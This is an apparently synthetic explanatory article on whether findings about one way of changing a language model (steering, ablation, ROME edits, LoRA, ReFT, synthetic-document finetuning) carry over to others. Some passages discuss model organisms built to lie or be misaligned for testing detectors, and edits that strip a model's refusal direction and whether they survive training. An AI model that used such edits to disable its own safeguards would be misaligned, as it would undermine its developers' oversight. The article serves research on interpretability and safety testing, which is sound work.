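# How far findings about one way of changing a language model carry over to others

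## The interventions compared and the kinds of findings made with them

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers and researchers can change what it writes by rewording its input, altering its weights (the numbers stored in the network), or altering its activations (the numbers it computes from the weights as it runs). An intervention is any deliberate change to a model's input, weights or activations that alters its behaviour.

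AI safety research depends heavily on interventions. Researchers train a model on bad data to see what goes wrong, or push its activations in some direction to see whether a safeguard fails. They also build models that lie, to test lie detectors on. Such a model is called a model organism, a term from biology. It is built to have a known behaviour on which others can test methods of detection or repair.

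The intervention that produced a finding is the source intervention, and another intervention to which people apply the finding is the target intervention. For example, if a lie detector works on models whose prompt instructs them to lie, and a company uses it on a model that learned to lie in training, prompting is the source and training is the target. In causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect, the general problem of whether findings carry over is called transportability. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers who study the insides of language models should adopt this vocabulary and specify the class of interventions each claim covers.

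### A transformer layer

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a stack of layers that share one design. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 of them in GPT-2 XL, an older model often used in this research). That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has two parts that add to the stream. Attention uses weight matrices to bring in information from the current and earlier positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. One weight matrix maps the vector to a new list of numbers, a nonlinear function transforms those, and a second matrix maps the result back into the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. The weights are the same for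 every input, so only the activations, the values the model computes as it processes the text, change from one input to the next.

Several interventions also rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept such as politeness or brevity corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of these vectors. The hypothesis need not hold everywhere. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways of adapting a model, uses a weaker version that requires only enough approximately linear structure for shifting a vector in some direction to have a predictable effect.

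### Eight ways to get shorter answers

A developer who wants a chat model to give shorter answers can start by prompting it, adding an instruction such as "Answer using at most three sentences" to the input. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged and affects the activations only by changing the input text. It requires no training, though Ostermann and colleagues note that its results can shift with the phrasing of an instruction or the order of the examples in the prompt.

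Activation steering changes a model's activations directly, usually by adding a fixed steering vector to the residual stream while the model runs, a form also called activation addition. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, 2023) got the vector from two contrasting prompts. They recorded each prompt's activations at a chosen layer, subtracted one set from the other, and multiplied the difference by a coefficient that sets the strength. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (*Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, 2024) used the same idea to control the length of responses. They ran requests with and without a phrase like "The answer should be brief", averaged the difference in activations, and added it on new requests. In their example, the reply to a request for a movie plot had 324 words without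 steering, 81 at a weight of 20, and 23 at a weight of 40.

Directional ablation instead removes whatever component the activations have along one chosen direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, do this at every layer and token position, which keeps the direction out of the residual stream entirely. To get shorter answers this way, the developer would need a direction for long-windedness. *ThinkEdit* (2025) presents a closely related method for the opposite purpose, because some reasoning models stop too early. The method removes a "short reasoning" component from the output weights of a few attention heads.

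To make a ROME-style edit, a researcher computes a low-rank change to one or a few weight matrices that replaces a stored fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). The method treats the second matrix of an MLP as a lookup table, with the subject as the key and the associated information as the value, and writes in a new pair. For example, an edit can make the model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. MEMIT and AlphaEdit are later, related methods. This kind of edit is poorly suited to making answers shorter, because a habit has no subject to look up. The nearest equivalent would be to edit how the model completes a sentence like "The ideal length of an answer is", and it is far from clear that this would make the model write less.

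Full finetuning is further training that may change every weight. The developer collects requests with short replies, and the training procedure adjusts the weights in many small steps until the model's own replies resemble them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of finetuning that can use the same data but trains fewer parameters. It freezes the original weights and learns an addition to each chosen matrix. This addition has low rank because it is the product of two thin matrices. *LoRA* (2021) reports that the method can cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

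Representation finetuning, or ReFT, also learns from those replies but keeps the weights frozen. Training produces a small function that edits the activations at chosen layers and token positions. *ReFT* (2024) proposes using a few token positions at the beginning and end of the prompt. The edit for short answers would then change only the prompt's activations and affect the reply through attention.

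Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) is less direct. A language model writes documents that describe some fact or behaviour as true, and the developer trains on them as if they were extra pretraining data, the large body of ordinary text a model first learns from. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) uses 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each in its standard run. To teach a model to give short answers, the developer might use invented news reports and product manuals that mention in passing how terse the assistant is, and these don't need to contain any short answers themselves.

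### Intervention geometry

All eight methods could make the developer's model terser, but they act on the network in very different ways. Intervention geometry describes those differences by five features. Place is where the intervention acts: the input, certain layers and token positions, or certain weight matrices. Rank is the number of independent directions along which it can push the activations, and size is how strongly it pushes them. Dependence on the input is whether the change it makes varies with the text. Time is whether it acts in training or at inference, when the finished model is running.

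| Intervention | Place | Rank | Size | Depends on the input? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Input text | No fixed limit | No direct dial | Yes | Inference |
| Activation steering | Residual stream, often one layer | One direction | A coefficient | Usually not | Inference |
| Directional ablation | Residual stream, all layers | One direction | No dial | Yes | Inference |
| ROME-style edit | One or a few MLP matrices | One in ROME, otherwise low | Follows from the new fact | Yes, strongest on the subject | One computed step after training |
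| LoRA | Chosen weight matrices | A low cap for each matrix | Result of training | Yes | Training |
| Full finetuning | Every weight | No cap | Result of training | Yes | Training |
| ReFT | Chosen layers and positions | A low cap for each edit | Result of training | Yes | Learned in training, applied at inference |

The table shows typical forms and leaves out some complications. A low-rank intervention can still be large. A LoRA adapter of rank 64 can push along up to 64 directions at every matrix it modifies, and it may modify hundreds of matrices. A method that acts on activations may also be equivalent to one that acts on weights. For example, Arditi and colleagues show that researchers can build directional ablation into the weights and get exactly the same behaviour.

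Steering lets a researcher set the size of the change directly. Directional ablation removes the component along a direction but gives no further control over the degree, which *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) lists among the method's limitations. In finetuning, the size depends on the learning rate, the amount of data and the length of training. A researcher can rescale a LoRA change afterwards, as Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) do in *How to train your model organism* to move a trained model part of the way back towards the original.

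The interventions differ in whether their effects depend on the input, which readers new to the field would probably overlook. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes steering and weight changes in one common form. A change to a weight matrix multiplies the incoming activation, so its effect varies with the text, whereas a steering vector adds the same amount whatever the text is. According to *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026), a prompt acts strongly on some tokens and hardly at all on others, and popular steering methods do not reproduce this pattern. Some steering does depend on the input, however. For instructions about format, Stolfo and colleagues set the steering strength with a fresh coefficient calculated from the current activations.

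The timing of an intervention matters in practice because it affects how easily a developer can undo it. A developer can switch off a steering vector and have the old model back, while finetuning, as Ostermann and colleagues observe, is hard to reverse. More fundamentally, an intervention during training acts on a model that is still changing, so the rest of the network can adapt to it. This cannot happen when someone adds a vector to a finished model. Researchers can also add a steering vector during training, while the weights are still being updated.

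Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) has no row in the table because its name describes the training data and does not specify the geometry. For example, the pipeline in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) starts from 11 key facts and generates 75 document types for each fact and 40 ideas for each type, which makes 33,000 document ideas. The model is then trained on the resulting documents with a LoRA adapter of rank 64, but full finetuning on the same documents would also be SDF.

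Training data is thus a separate variable from geometry, and so is the training objective, the score that training is meant to improve. Supervised finetuning trains a model to reproduce given replies. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. A developer could teach brevity with short replies, with pairs in which the short reply is preferred, or with documents about a terse assistant, all through the same LoRA adapter. Wang and colleagues vary the objective (supervised finetuning or DPO) and whether ordinary chat data is included, using LoRA throughout.

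Comparisons often vary several things at once. A steering vector made from a few dozen prompts differs from full finetuning on thousands of conversations in the place, rank and time of the intervention, and also in the data and objective. If the two resulting models behave differently, the comparison cannot show which of these differences is responsible.

### Five kinds of finding

How much this matters depends on what kind of finding is carried from the source to the target. The most modest finding is that an effect can occur, which one clear case is enough to establish. For example, if finetuning on short answers to cooking questions makes a model curt on every topic, then narrow training can have broad effects. Extending the finding requires showing that the target intervention can produce the effect too. Part of this argument is sometimes easy. Full finetuning can change every weight,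 so it can make any weight change that LoRA makes. It is less certain that an ordinary full finetuning run on the same data would make the same change, since training settles on one of many possible solutions.

A finding about the size of an effect is harder to carry over from one intervention to another. Suppose steering at a coefficient of 20 halves the average length of answers. A LoRA run has no steering coefficient, so the two interventions have to be compared on a common scale, for instance at strengths that reduce the coherence of the text equally. The comparison also has to use the same requests and the same measure of length. The direction of the effect may carry over even if its size does not. That is enough for some purposes, but a developer deciding whether a risk is tolerable usually needs to know the size.

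Findings that an effect doesn't occur, including findings that a safeguard holds, are the riskiest to extend to other interventions. They are claims about every intervention of some class, and an experiment tries only a few. For example, a developer might worry that a model giving shorter answers will omit safety warnings. The developer steers the model towards short answers at ten different strengths, and the warnings remain each time. This is evidence about one direction at one layer. Finetuning can change the model along many directions at many layers, and a single model finetuned for short answers that dropped its warnings would refute the general claim that warnings survive brevity. A negative result should therefore come from an intervention at least as powerful as the one it is extended to, whereas a finding that an effect is possible carries over more easily from a restricted intervention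 to a freer one. Even a failure to produce the effect with full finetuning covers only the data, objective and amount of training used.

Other findings concern mechanism, meaning which internal component or direction causes a behaviour. Joshi and colleagues sort the evidence for these findings using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder". On the lowest rung, a researcher observes that two things occur together. On the middle rung, the researcher changes one and observes the effect on the other. The top rung concerns what would have happened on the same input under a different intervention. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. If a brevity vector shortens answers, it is sufficient for shortening them under the conditions of the test. It may not be necessary, however, and the model may not use it when a user asks for a short answer.

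In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allows. They attributed this more to the field's unsettled terminology than to unreliable results. The gap between claim and evidence widens when a finding about steering is applied to finetuning, because a finetuned model may produce short answers through a different mechanism. Checking this requires looking inside the finetuned model, for example by removing the brevity direction and seeing whether the long answers return.

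The remaining kind of finding is that a detection tool works. Many such tools are probes, simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations. A probe responds to whatever trace the intervention leaves, which may have little to do with the behaviour. For example, a probe trained to tell models steered to be terse from normal ones could score perfectly by detecting the added vector, which is present in the same layer on every prompt. A finetuned model with equally short answers contains no such vector. For the finding to carry over, the target intervention has to leave the trace the tool depends on, and the tool must not flag harmless models that happen to answer briefly.

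Researchers test detection tools on model organisms because they need to know the right answer, and the builder of an organism knows what is in it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out that when misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend) arises naturally, the ground truth is often unknown and confounding variables are hard to control. But building an organism is itself an intervention, with a geometry, a dataset and an objective, and any of these can leave marks that a naturally misaligned model would lack.

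Wang and colleagues therefore want builders to check more than the planted behaviour. An organism trained to answer in one sentence whenever a user mentions money must do so on those requests and no others. It should also keep the original model's knowledge and conversational ability, and neither its reasoning nor its activations should carry obvious signs of the special training. Otherwise a tool may succeed because the training left an unrealistic clue, or fail because the organism can no longer hold a normal conversation, and neither result would be much evidence about the models the tool is meant for.

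## Steering vectors, weight updates and representation finetuning: when they are equivalent

The surest way to carry a finding from one intervention to another, such as from a steering vector to a weight change, is to show that both produce the same output on every input. Anything learned from the outputs of one then holds for the other. Simple algebra shows this for a few pairs of interventions, but most pairs match only approximately, for small changes or on average over many test questions. Papers call both cases "equivalent".

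### Exact equivalences

A linear layer multiplies an incoming activation h by a weight matrix W and adds a bias c, a fixed list of numbers, so its output is Wh + c. Adding a steering vector v with coefficient m makes the output Wh + c + mv, which is what an ordinary layer with the bias c + mv would produce. Adding a constant steering vector is therefore a very restricted kind of weight change, as Xu and colleagues point out. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) states that activation addition "cannot be absorbed into weights". That is true of weight matrices, which multiply the input, but a bias can absorb the steering vector. Many current models have no biases in these layers, so a developer would first have to add one.

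A steering vector is equivalent to a bias only if the developer adds the vector at every token position with the same coefficient. A bias cannot reproduce the effect of a vector that the developer adds only at prompt tokens, or one whose strength the developer recalculates for each input, as Stolfo and colleagues do for formatting instructions.

Similar algebra explains why Arditi and colleagues could build directional ablation into the weights without changing its effect. Let d be a direction of length 1. The component of h along d is the dot product d·h (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results), and ablation subtracts it: h′ = h − d(d·h). With h = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The residual stream is a sum of pieces, one from the token itself and one from each attention block and MLP. If none of the pieces has a component along d, the sum has none either.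 A piece has the form Wz, where z is the input to the last matrix before the stream, and removing its component along d gives

Wz − d(dᵀWz) = (W − ddᵀW)z.

Replacing W by W − ddᵀW thus has the same effect as ablation at inference. The developer must do this for the token embedding, the output matrix of every attention block and the second matrix of every MLP, and must also change each bias c that writes to the stream to c − d(d·c). If the developer missed even one matrix or bias, the direction would re-enter the stream at that layer.

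A LoRA update of rank 1 is the product of a column b and a row aᵀ. With this update, a layer with weights W and input h computes (W + baᵀ)h = Wh + b(a·h), so the update always adds b scaled by a number that depends on the input. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, describe such an update as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight. ROME's edits to stored facts have the same rank-1 form.

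The dependence on the input can reverse the effect. Suppose b pushes towards brevity, and two requests produce activations with a·h = 2 and a·h = −1. The update adds 2b to the first and −b to the second, so it pushes one answer to be shorter and the other to be longer. No fixed vector can do this, because it adds the same thing to both. If the two requests are equally common, the closest fixed vector (by squared error) is the average, 0.5b, which gives the first request a quarter of the update's push and pushes the second the wrong way. But if a·h only varied between 9 and 11, the fixed vector 10b would be off by at most about 11%. How well a steering vector can approximate a LoRA update therefore depends on how much a·h varies over the inputs that matter.

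### LoReFT between steering and LoRA

The main form of representation finetuning, LoReFT, can behave like any of these. In *ReFT*, the edit to an activation is

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Mh + c − Rh),

where R, M and c are learned. The rows of R are a few directions of length 1, all perpendicular to one another. Rh gives the current coordinates of h along those directions, Mh + c gives the coordinates it should have, and Rᵀ writes the difference back. Everything perpendicular to the chosen directions stays as it was.

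With a single direction u, M becomes a single row w, and the edit adds u((w − u)·h + c). If w = u, the terms that depend on the input cancel, leaving the constant steering vector cu. If w and c are both zero, the edit is directional ablation along u. If only c is zero, it has the form of a rank-1 LoRA update with a = w − u. In general, the edit adds both a constant amount of u and an amount that depends on the input. With c = 3, it would add 5u and 2u for the two requests in the example above.

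| Intervention | What it adds | Can the sign change with the input? | Exact counterpart in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant steering vector | mv | No | A changed bias |
| Directional ablation | −d(d·h) | Yes | Projection of d out of every matrix and bias that writes to the stream |
| Rank-1 LoRA | b(a·h) | Yes | It is a weight change |
| LoReFT with one direction | u((w − u)·h + c) | Yes | None in general |

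LoReFT has no general counterpart in the weights. It edits the residual stream only at chosen token positions, whereas a weight acts at all of them. The stream also has no weight matrix of its own and feeds every later layer, so to reproduce the edit in the weights, a developer would have to change everything that reads from the stream. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) shows that a linear edit placed immediately before one matrix is the same as a low-rank change to that matrix, but this does not make it equivalent to a LoRA adapter trained throughout a nonlinear transformer.

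*The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) proves a broader result for a method that steers through sparse features, which are directions in a learned dictionary, with only a few active at a time. If the model is approximately linear near the current activation, this steering amounts to a restricted LoRA-style update plus a bias. Both the update and its rank depend on the input, so the theorem gives a matching weight change for each input. This is a much weaker result than showing that one adapter matches on all inputs.

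The parameter counts reflect this in-between position. According to *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), in a model of width n, a steering vector and its strength together have n + 1 parameters, and a ReFT edit of rank r has 2rn + 1. With n = 4,096 and r = 4, the steering vector has 4,097 parameters and the ReFT edit has 32,769. A rank-4 LoRA update to one square matrix of the same width has almost the same number as the ReFT edit, 32,768. *ReFT* reports using 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA, so the difference must come from making fewer edits, at a few layers and positions.

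### The first-order argument

When steering and finetuning are not exactly equivalent, the usual argument is that they still approximately agree for small changes. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for the gated MLP found in most current language models. This MLP multiplies the activation h by two matrices, W₁ and W₂. It applies a nonlinear function φ to W₁h and multiplies the result entry by entry (⊙) with W₂h, which gives p = φ(W₁h) ⊙ W₂h. A third matrix, W₃, then maps p to the output W₃p.

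If a researcher adds a small vector δ to h before the MLP, the output changes by approximately

W₃[φ′(W₁h) ⊙ W₂h ⊙ W₁δ + φ(W₁h) ⊙ W₂δ],

where φ′ is the slope of φ. If finetuning changes the three matrices by small amounts ΔW₁, ΔW₂ and ΔW₃, the output changes by approximately

W₃[φ′(W₁h) ⊙ W₂h ⊙ (ΔW₁)h + φ(W₁h) ⊙ (ΔW₂)h] + (ΔW₃)p.

The brackets match if a single δ satisfies both W₁δ = (ΔW₁)h and W₂δ = (ΔW₂)h. Since both right-hand sides depend on h, δ generally has to change with the input. The last term, (ΔW₃)p, has no counterpart in steering before the MLP.

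Steering after the MLP can supply the missing term, but it misses part of what finetuning changes, because some information bypasses the MLP through the residual stream. Adila and colleagues measured a Llama model and found that the MLP's output accounted for only 40 to 70% of the size of the block's output, depending on the layer. They therefore steer at the end of each block, after the model has added the MLP's output to the residual stream.

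The experiments covered four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and six benchmarks of commonsense, mathematics and long-context reasoning. On average, post-block steering came within 0.2 to 0.9% of the accuracy of full finetuning while training about 0.04% of the parameters. This steering is a trained low-rank function of the activation, applied at every layer, so it is much closer to LoRA than to a constant vector. When one constant vector was trained per layer instead, the average shortfall was 1.7 to 4.7 points, and Qwen3-4B lost nearly 12 on one long-context task. Constant vectors therefore recovered most of the gain from finetuning, but the rest required a change that depends on the input.

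These experiments also complicate the comparison of ReFT with LoRA. In 2024, *ReFT* reported state-of-the-art results on commonsense reasoning, instruction-following and language understanding, but not on arithmetic, which it also tested. Adila and colleagues ran ReFT at all layers with the same small number of parameters as their own method, and it fell 2.8 to 10.9 points short of full finetuning. LoRA, with roughly ten times the parameters, was at most 2.2 points behind, and on Qwen3-4B it beat both full finetuning and post-block steering. ReFT scored slightly higher than LoRA on open-ended instructions, but the difference was smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Neither method seems consistently better, and how they compare depends a good deal on the task and on which layers ReFT edits.

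Two models can also be equally accurate without being equivalent. If each answers 80% of questions correctly, they may fail on entirely different ones, in which case they disagree on 40% of the test. Adila and Cooper's blog post *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning* tests equivalence more directly. They calculated the exact vectors that would turn the original model's activations into the finetuned model's, then replaced those vectors with the linear function of the activations that best approximated them. The exact vectors reproduced the finetuned model's output probabilities perfectly, but the linear approximation matched them only about as well as ReFT did, or worse. Linear steering trained directly on the task still reached nearly the accuracy of full finetuning, probably by changing the activations in a somewhat different way.

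A toy model that acts on a single number, adapted from an example by Adila and colleagues, shows how this can happen. The block computes x + F(x), where F(x) is x for positive inputs and zero otherwise. For x = 2, finetuning that triples F changes the output from 4 to 8, and steering that doubles the whole output also gives 8. For x = −1, the finetuned block still gives −1, but the steered one gives −2. The two interventions give the same output for every positive input, so a researcher who tested only positive inputs would wrongly conclude that they are equivalent.

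Adila and colleagues describe their link between weights and activations as local and first-order, and say it may not hold when the changes are large. Safety research often uses large changes on purpose, for example by increasing a steering coefficient until a behaviour appears. Adila and colleagues also did not study side effects comprehensively.

Xu and colleagues varied the strength of steering vectors, LoRA and direct training of one weight matrix in two models of 7 and 9 billion parameters. With all three methods, as strength increased, the model's preference for the target concept first rose in proportion and then levelled off, while its ability to produce a coherent, relevant answer declined. This is good evidence that the methods share a general pattern of response. However, the curves are averages, so the methods could still produce different answers to the same prompt.

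### Turning trained weights into vectors

A more demanding test is to start from a finetuned model and measure how much of its behaviour a constant vector can reproduce. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) multiply a LoRA update by a strength s and calculate how fast the activations change as s rises from zero. This gives a vector for each prompt, and they average these vectors over many prompts to get the steering vector. The method introduces two errors, and they prove bounds on both. The activations don't change linearly with s, so the linear estimate gets worse as s grows. The rate of change also differs between prompts, and the average discards that difference, as 0.5b did above.

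The study trained LoRA adapters to make three small models use laboured analogies, bullet points or archaic language, and tested every combination of the three habits. Vectors from its full method, applied at a single layer, produced the intended habit 46.4% of the time, against 30.3% for the best competing steering method. The LoRA adapters, merged and applied at all layers, produced it 79.9% of the time.

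Applying the vectors at all layers makes the comparison fairer, but how much of the behaviour survives the conversion then depends heavily on the model. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B the vectors reached 81.2%, not far below the adapters' 92.4%. On Mistral-7B they reached only 35.4%, against 78.9% for the adapters. The Mistral adapters produced analogies in 76.0% of cases, and the vectors in 0.3%.

Meral and colleagues got much better results with diffusion transformers, which generate images and video by starting from noise and refining it over many steps. The models' developers had improved them by reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts a model to raise a score, here for things like legible text in the image or human preference. Meral and colleagues froze each original model and added constant vectors to the outputs of its blocks. The vectors could differ between blocks and between early and late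 steps, but they were the same for every prompt. For one model, the vectors had 1/65 as many parameters as the LoRA adapter they imitated.

The vectors recovered 90.0 to 96.3% of the RL gain in six image models, and 89.8% and 111.9% in two video models. The researchers fitted these vectors to reproduce the predictions of the RL-trained model. Averaging the difference in activations between the RL-trained model and the original, which is closer to how people usually make steering vectors, recovered as little as 12.2% in one image model and at most 79.0% in any of the eight. A failure with averaged vectors is therefore weak evidence that no constant vector would work.

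A constant vector can help a model write whichever words a prompt requests because the rest of the network makes the vector's effect specific to the prompt. Image tokens take in information from text tokens through attention, and the vector changes what information they take in. When Meral and colleagues restored the original text information at that point, the vectors kept only 20.5% of their gain in legible text and the RL-trained model kept only 26.4% of its gain, so the two seem to work in much the same way. They also had similar side effects. When the training target was human preference, the steered and RL-trained models both lost nearly half of the original model's colour variation and a similar amount of variety between images for the same prompt.

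The result did not extend to supervised finetuning that taught the model something new. When a generator had been trained to draw a fictional person, constant vectors recovered only 68 to 83% of the gain, and a LoRA adapter of the same size recovered more. Meral and colleagues suggest that RL mostly steers a model towards what it can already compute. If so, a constant vector can reasonably stand in for training that brings out an existing ability, but is a poorer substitute for training that adds a new one. They also cite language-model studies in which steering vectors trained on a mathematics reward matched or nearly matched full RL. But their own experiments are all on images and video, and Mistral's missing analogies are a reason not to assume that the result holds for language models in general.

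### One direction, different side effects

Even when two interventions use the same direction, how it is applied affects what else changes. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) converts an ordinary steering vector into weight edits to individual attention heads and MLP neurons. Each edit has the form λvkᵀ, where v is the steering direction scaled to length 1. The row kᵀ points along vᵀW, where W is the component's weight matrix, so the edit acts most strongly on inputs for which the component already writes along v. The number λ is positive if the component supports the behaviour on average, negative if it opposes it, and zero if the connection is weak. Directional ablation is the special case in which each λ exactly cancels what the component writes along v.

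They compared these edits with three ways of steering activations, at settings that left the model equally good at unrelated tasks. The edits did 17.2% better than the best steering baseline on safety (refusing harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks), 9.8% better on truthfulness and 12.2% better at shortening a model's reasoning. Editing a few attention heads was enough for safety and truthfulness, but shortening the reasoning required small edits to MLP neurons across many layers. Two of the methods that steer at a single layer barely shortened it. The measured side effects of a steering vector therefore depend on both the vector and how it is applied, so someone who writes the same direction into the weights component by component has to measure them again.

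### What later training does to an equivalent edit

All of this applies to a model whose training is over. Developers often train a model further after changing it, and two interventions that produce identical outputs beforehand may respond differently to that training. Directional ablation applied at inference keeps removing the direction from the residual stream however the weights change. If the same projection is written into the weights instead, later training can make the model write along the direction again. A steering vector and its matching bias also stop being equivalent if training updates the bias but not the vector.

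Glass and colleagues tested how long steering lasts once it is written into a model's weights. They edited five open-weight chat models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, then finetuned all the weights on ordinary data that was not chosen to undo the steering. To steer towards brevity, one of the two behaviours they tested, they found a direction d from contrasting prompts, as in ordinary steering, and changed the matrices that write to the residual stream from W to W + s·ddᵀW. With s = 0.5, a component of 2 along d becomes 3. The edit can only amplify a component that is already there. They tuned s separately for each layer because a uniform setting of 1 had produced degenerate text.

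On 300 requests for a very brief summary, the edit cut the average answer from 107.8 tokens to 60.7. Glass and colleagues then calculated how much of the reduction survived further training. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average length fell from 169.8 tokens to 85.1 after the edit, and to 70.2 after supervised finetuning. The surviving share is (169.8 − 70.2)/(169.8 − 85.1), or 1.18, which is above 1 because the answers became even shorter after finetuning. For SOLAR-10.7B, the length fell from 126.5 to 72.1 and then rose to 128.2, so none of the reduction survived. The average share over the five models was 0.73.

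After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model scores the answers, the average was 1.03. Glass and colleagues also trained unedited models with RLHF, and these gave answers of 95.9 tokens, against 59.4 for the edited models, so the edit clearly caused most of the brevity. They report no such control for brevity under supervised finetuning, so some of the edit's apparent survival there may come from finetuning itself shortening answers.

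The second behaviour was refusal, which they suppressed by wholly or partly removing its direction. The edit lost 69% of its effect under supervised finetuning and 2% under RLHF. The two procedures used different data and settings, so this gap can't be attributed to RLHF itself. About 0.1% of the supervised examples were explicit refusals, which directly trained the behaviour the edit had suppressed. Glass and colleagues think the loss depends on how strongly the training opposes the edit. That fits their results, but they did not test it by varying the number of refusals.

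Training left the edit almost intact in the weights. Glass and colleagues measured how strongly the matrices wrote along d before the edit, after it and after training. On average, training reversed only 0.4% of the change made by the edit. Even for brevity under supervised finetuning, where SOLAR returned fully to long answers, no model's figure exceeded 0.1%. Training did change the weights along d, by 2.9 times as much as along random directions, but in a pattern nearly unrelated to the one the edit had altered (an average cosine similarity of 0.071, where 1 would mean the same pattern). The behaviour must have returned through some other mechanism, which the study did not identify. A developer who found the edit intact in the weights would therefore learn very little about whether it still worked.

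The study did not include models that learned brevity through finetuning alone, so it cannot show whether trained brevity would have lasted longer than steered brevity. That comparison matters a great deal for judging whether findings about one method carry over to the other. The study also did not test later training with LoRA.

When two methods are exactly equivalent, any finding about the outputs of one, including side effects, therefore applies to the other, as long as the model isn't changed further and the conditions for equivalence hold at every token position. Findings about durability may not carry over, nor may findings from tools that inspect the weights, because those tools can detect a changed bias but not a steering vector added at inference. An approximate equivalence covers only the tested inputs and strengths, and often only an average score on them, so researchers have to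 test for side effects on other inputs separately.

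## Causal tracing as a guide to where to edit facts

Changing a fact in a language model requires choosing which weights to edit. Meng and colleagues chose the weights for ROME using causal tracing, a method that alters activations to find where a model recalls a fact. Tracing changes activations during a single run, while ROME changes weights permanently, so they used a finding about mechanism from one kind of intervention to guide another.

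### Three runs of the model

Causal tracing starts with a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". In the clean run, the researcher records every activation. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer, which obscures the subject and usually makes the model get the answer wrong. The third run repeats the corrupted run, but the researcher restores the clean activation at one layer and token position, and the model computes the rest from there. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carried information the model needs for the answer. Repeating the third run for every layer and position maps where the information is.

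In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923 on the clean run and 0.001 on the corrupted run. If restoring one activation raised that second probability to 0.4, the tracing effect would be 0.399, or 43% of the drop caused by the noise. In practice, researchers often restore several neighbouring layers at once.

Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring one layer-15 state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Effects were also strong in the last layers at the end of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce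 the answer there. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs recall facts about a subject while the model processes the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

### The ROME update

ROME treats the second matrix W of one such MLP as a lookup table. The key k is the list of numbers that enters the matrix when the model reads a subject, and the matrix writes the value Wk to the residual stream. To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, the researcher needs a new matrix Ŵ that returns a new value v\* for the Space Needle's key k\* while changing the values for other keys as little as possible.

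Meng and colleagues get k\* by averaging the activations at the last token of the subject's name over short random texts placed before the name. They find v\* by optimizing for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP outputs it at that token. A penalty keeps the model's predictions for "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a landmark.

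The update then follows from least squares. Let the columns of K be the existing keys and the columns of V their values, and suppose that W is the best linear fit of V to K. This means that WC = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ. The task is to minimize the squared error ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*. By the method of Lagrange multipliers, the minimum satisfies

ŴC − VKᵀ = Λk\*ᵀ

for some column Λ. Replacing VKᵀ by WC and multiplying by the inverse of C gives

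Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ.

The condition Ŵk\* = v\* then fixes Λ:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)·k\*).

The numerator is the gap between the value the researcher wants and the one the matrix gives now. The factor C⁻¹ makes the edit change the output less along the directions that other keys use most. For example, suppose keys have two entries and C = diag(4, 1), so ordinary text uses the first entry more heavily. If k\* = (1, 1), then C⁻¹k\* = (0.25, 1) and the denominator is 1.25. The edit adds the whole gap to the output for k\*, 80% of it to the output for the key (0, 1), and only 20% to the output for the key (1, 0). Since nobody has a list of a model's keys, Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

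Meng et al. tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements they compiled to test it. On GPT-2 XL, the edit made the false answer more likely than the true one in 100% of cases for the original prompt and 96.4% for paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, the true answer was more likely in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing.

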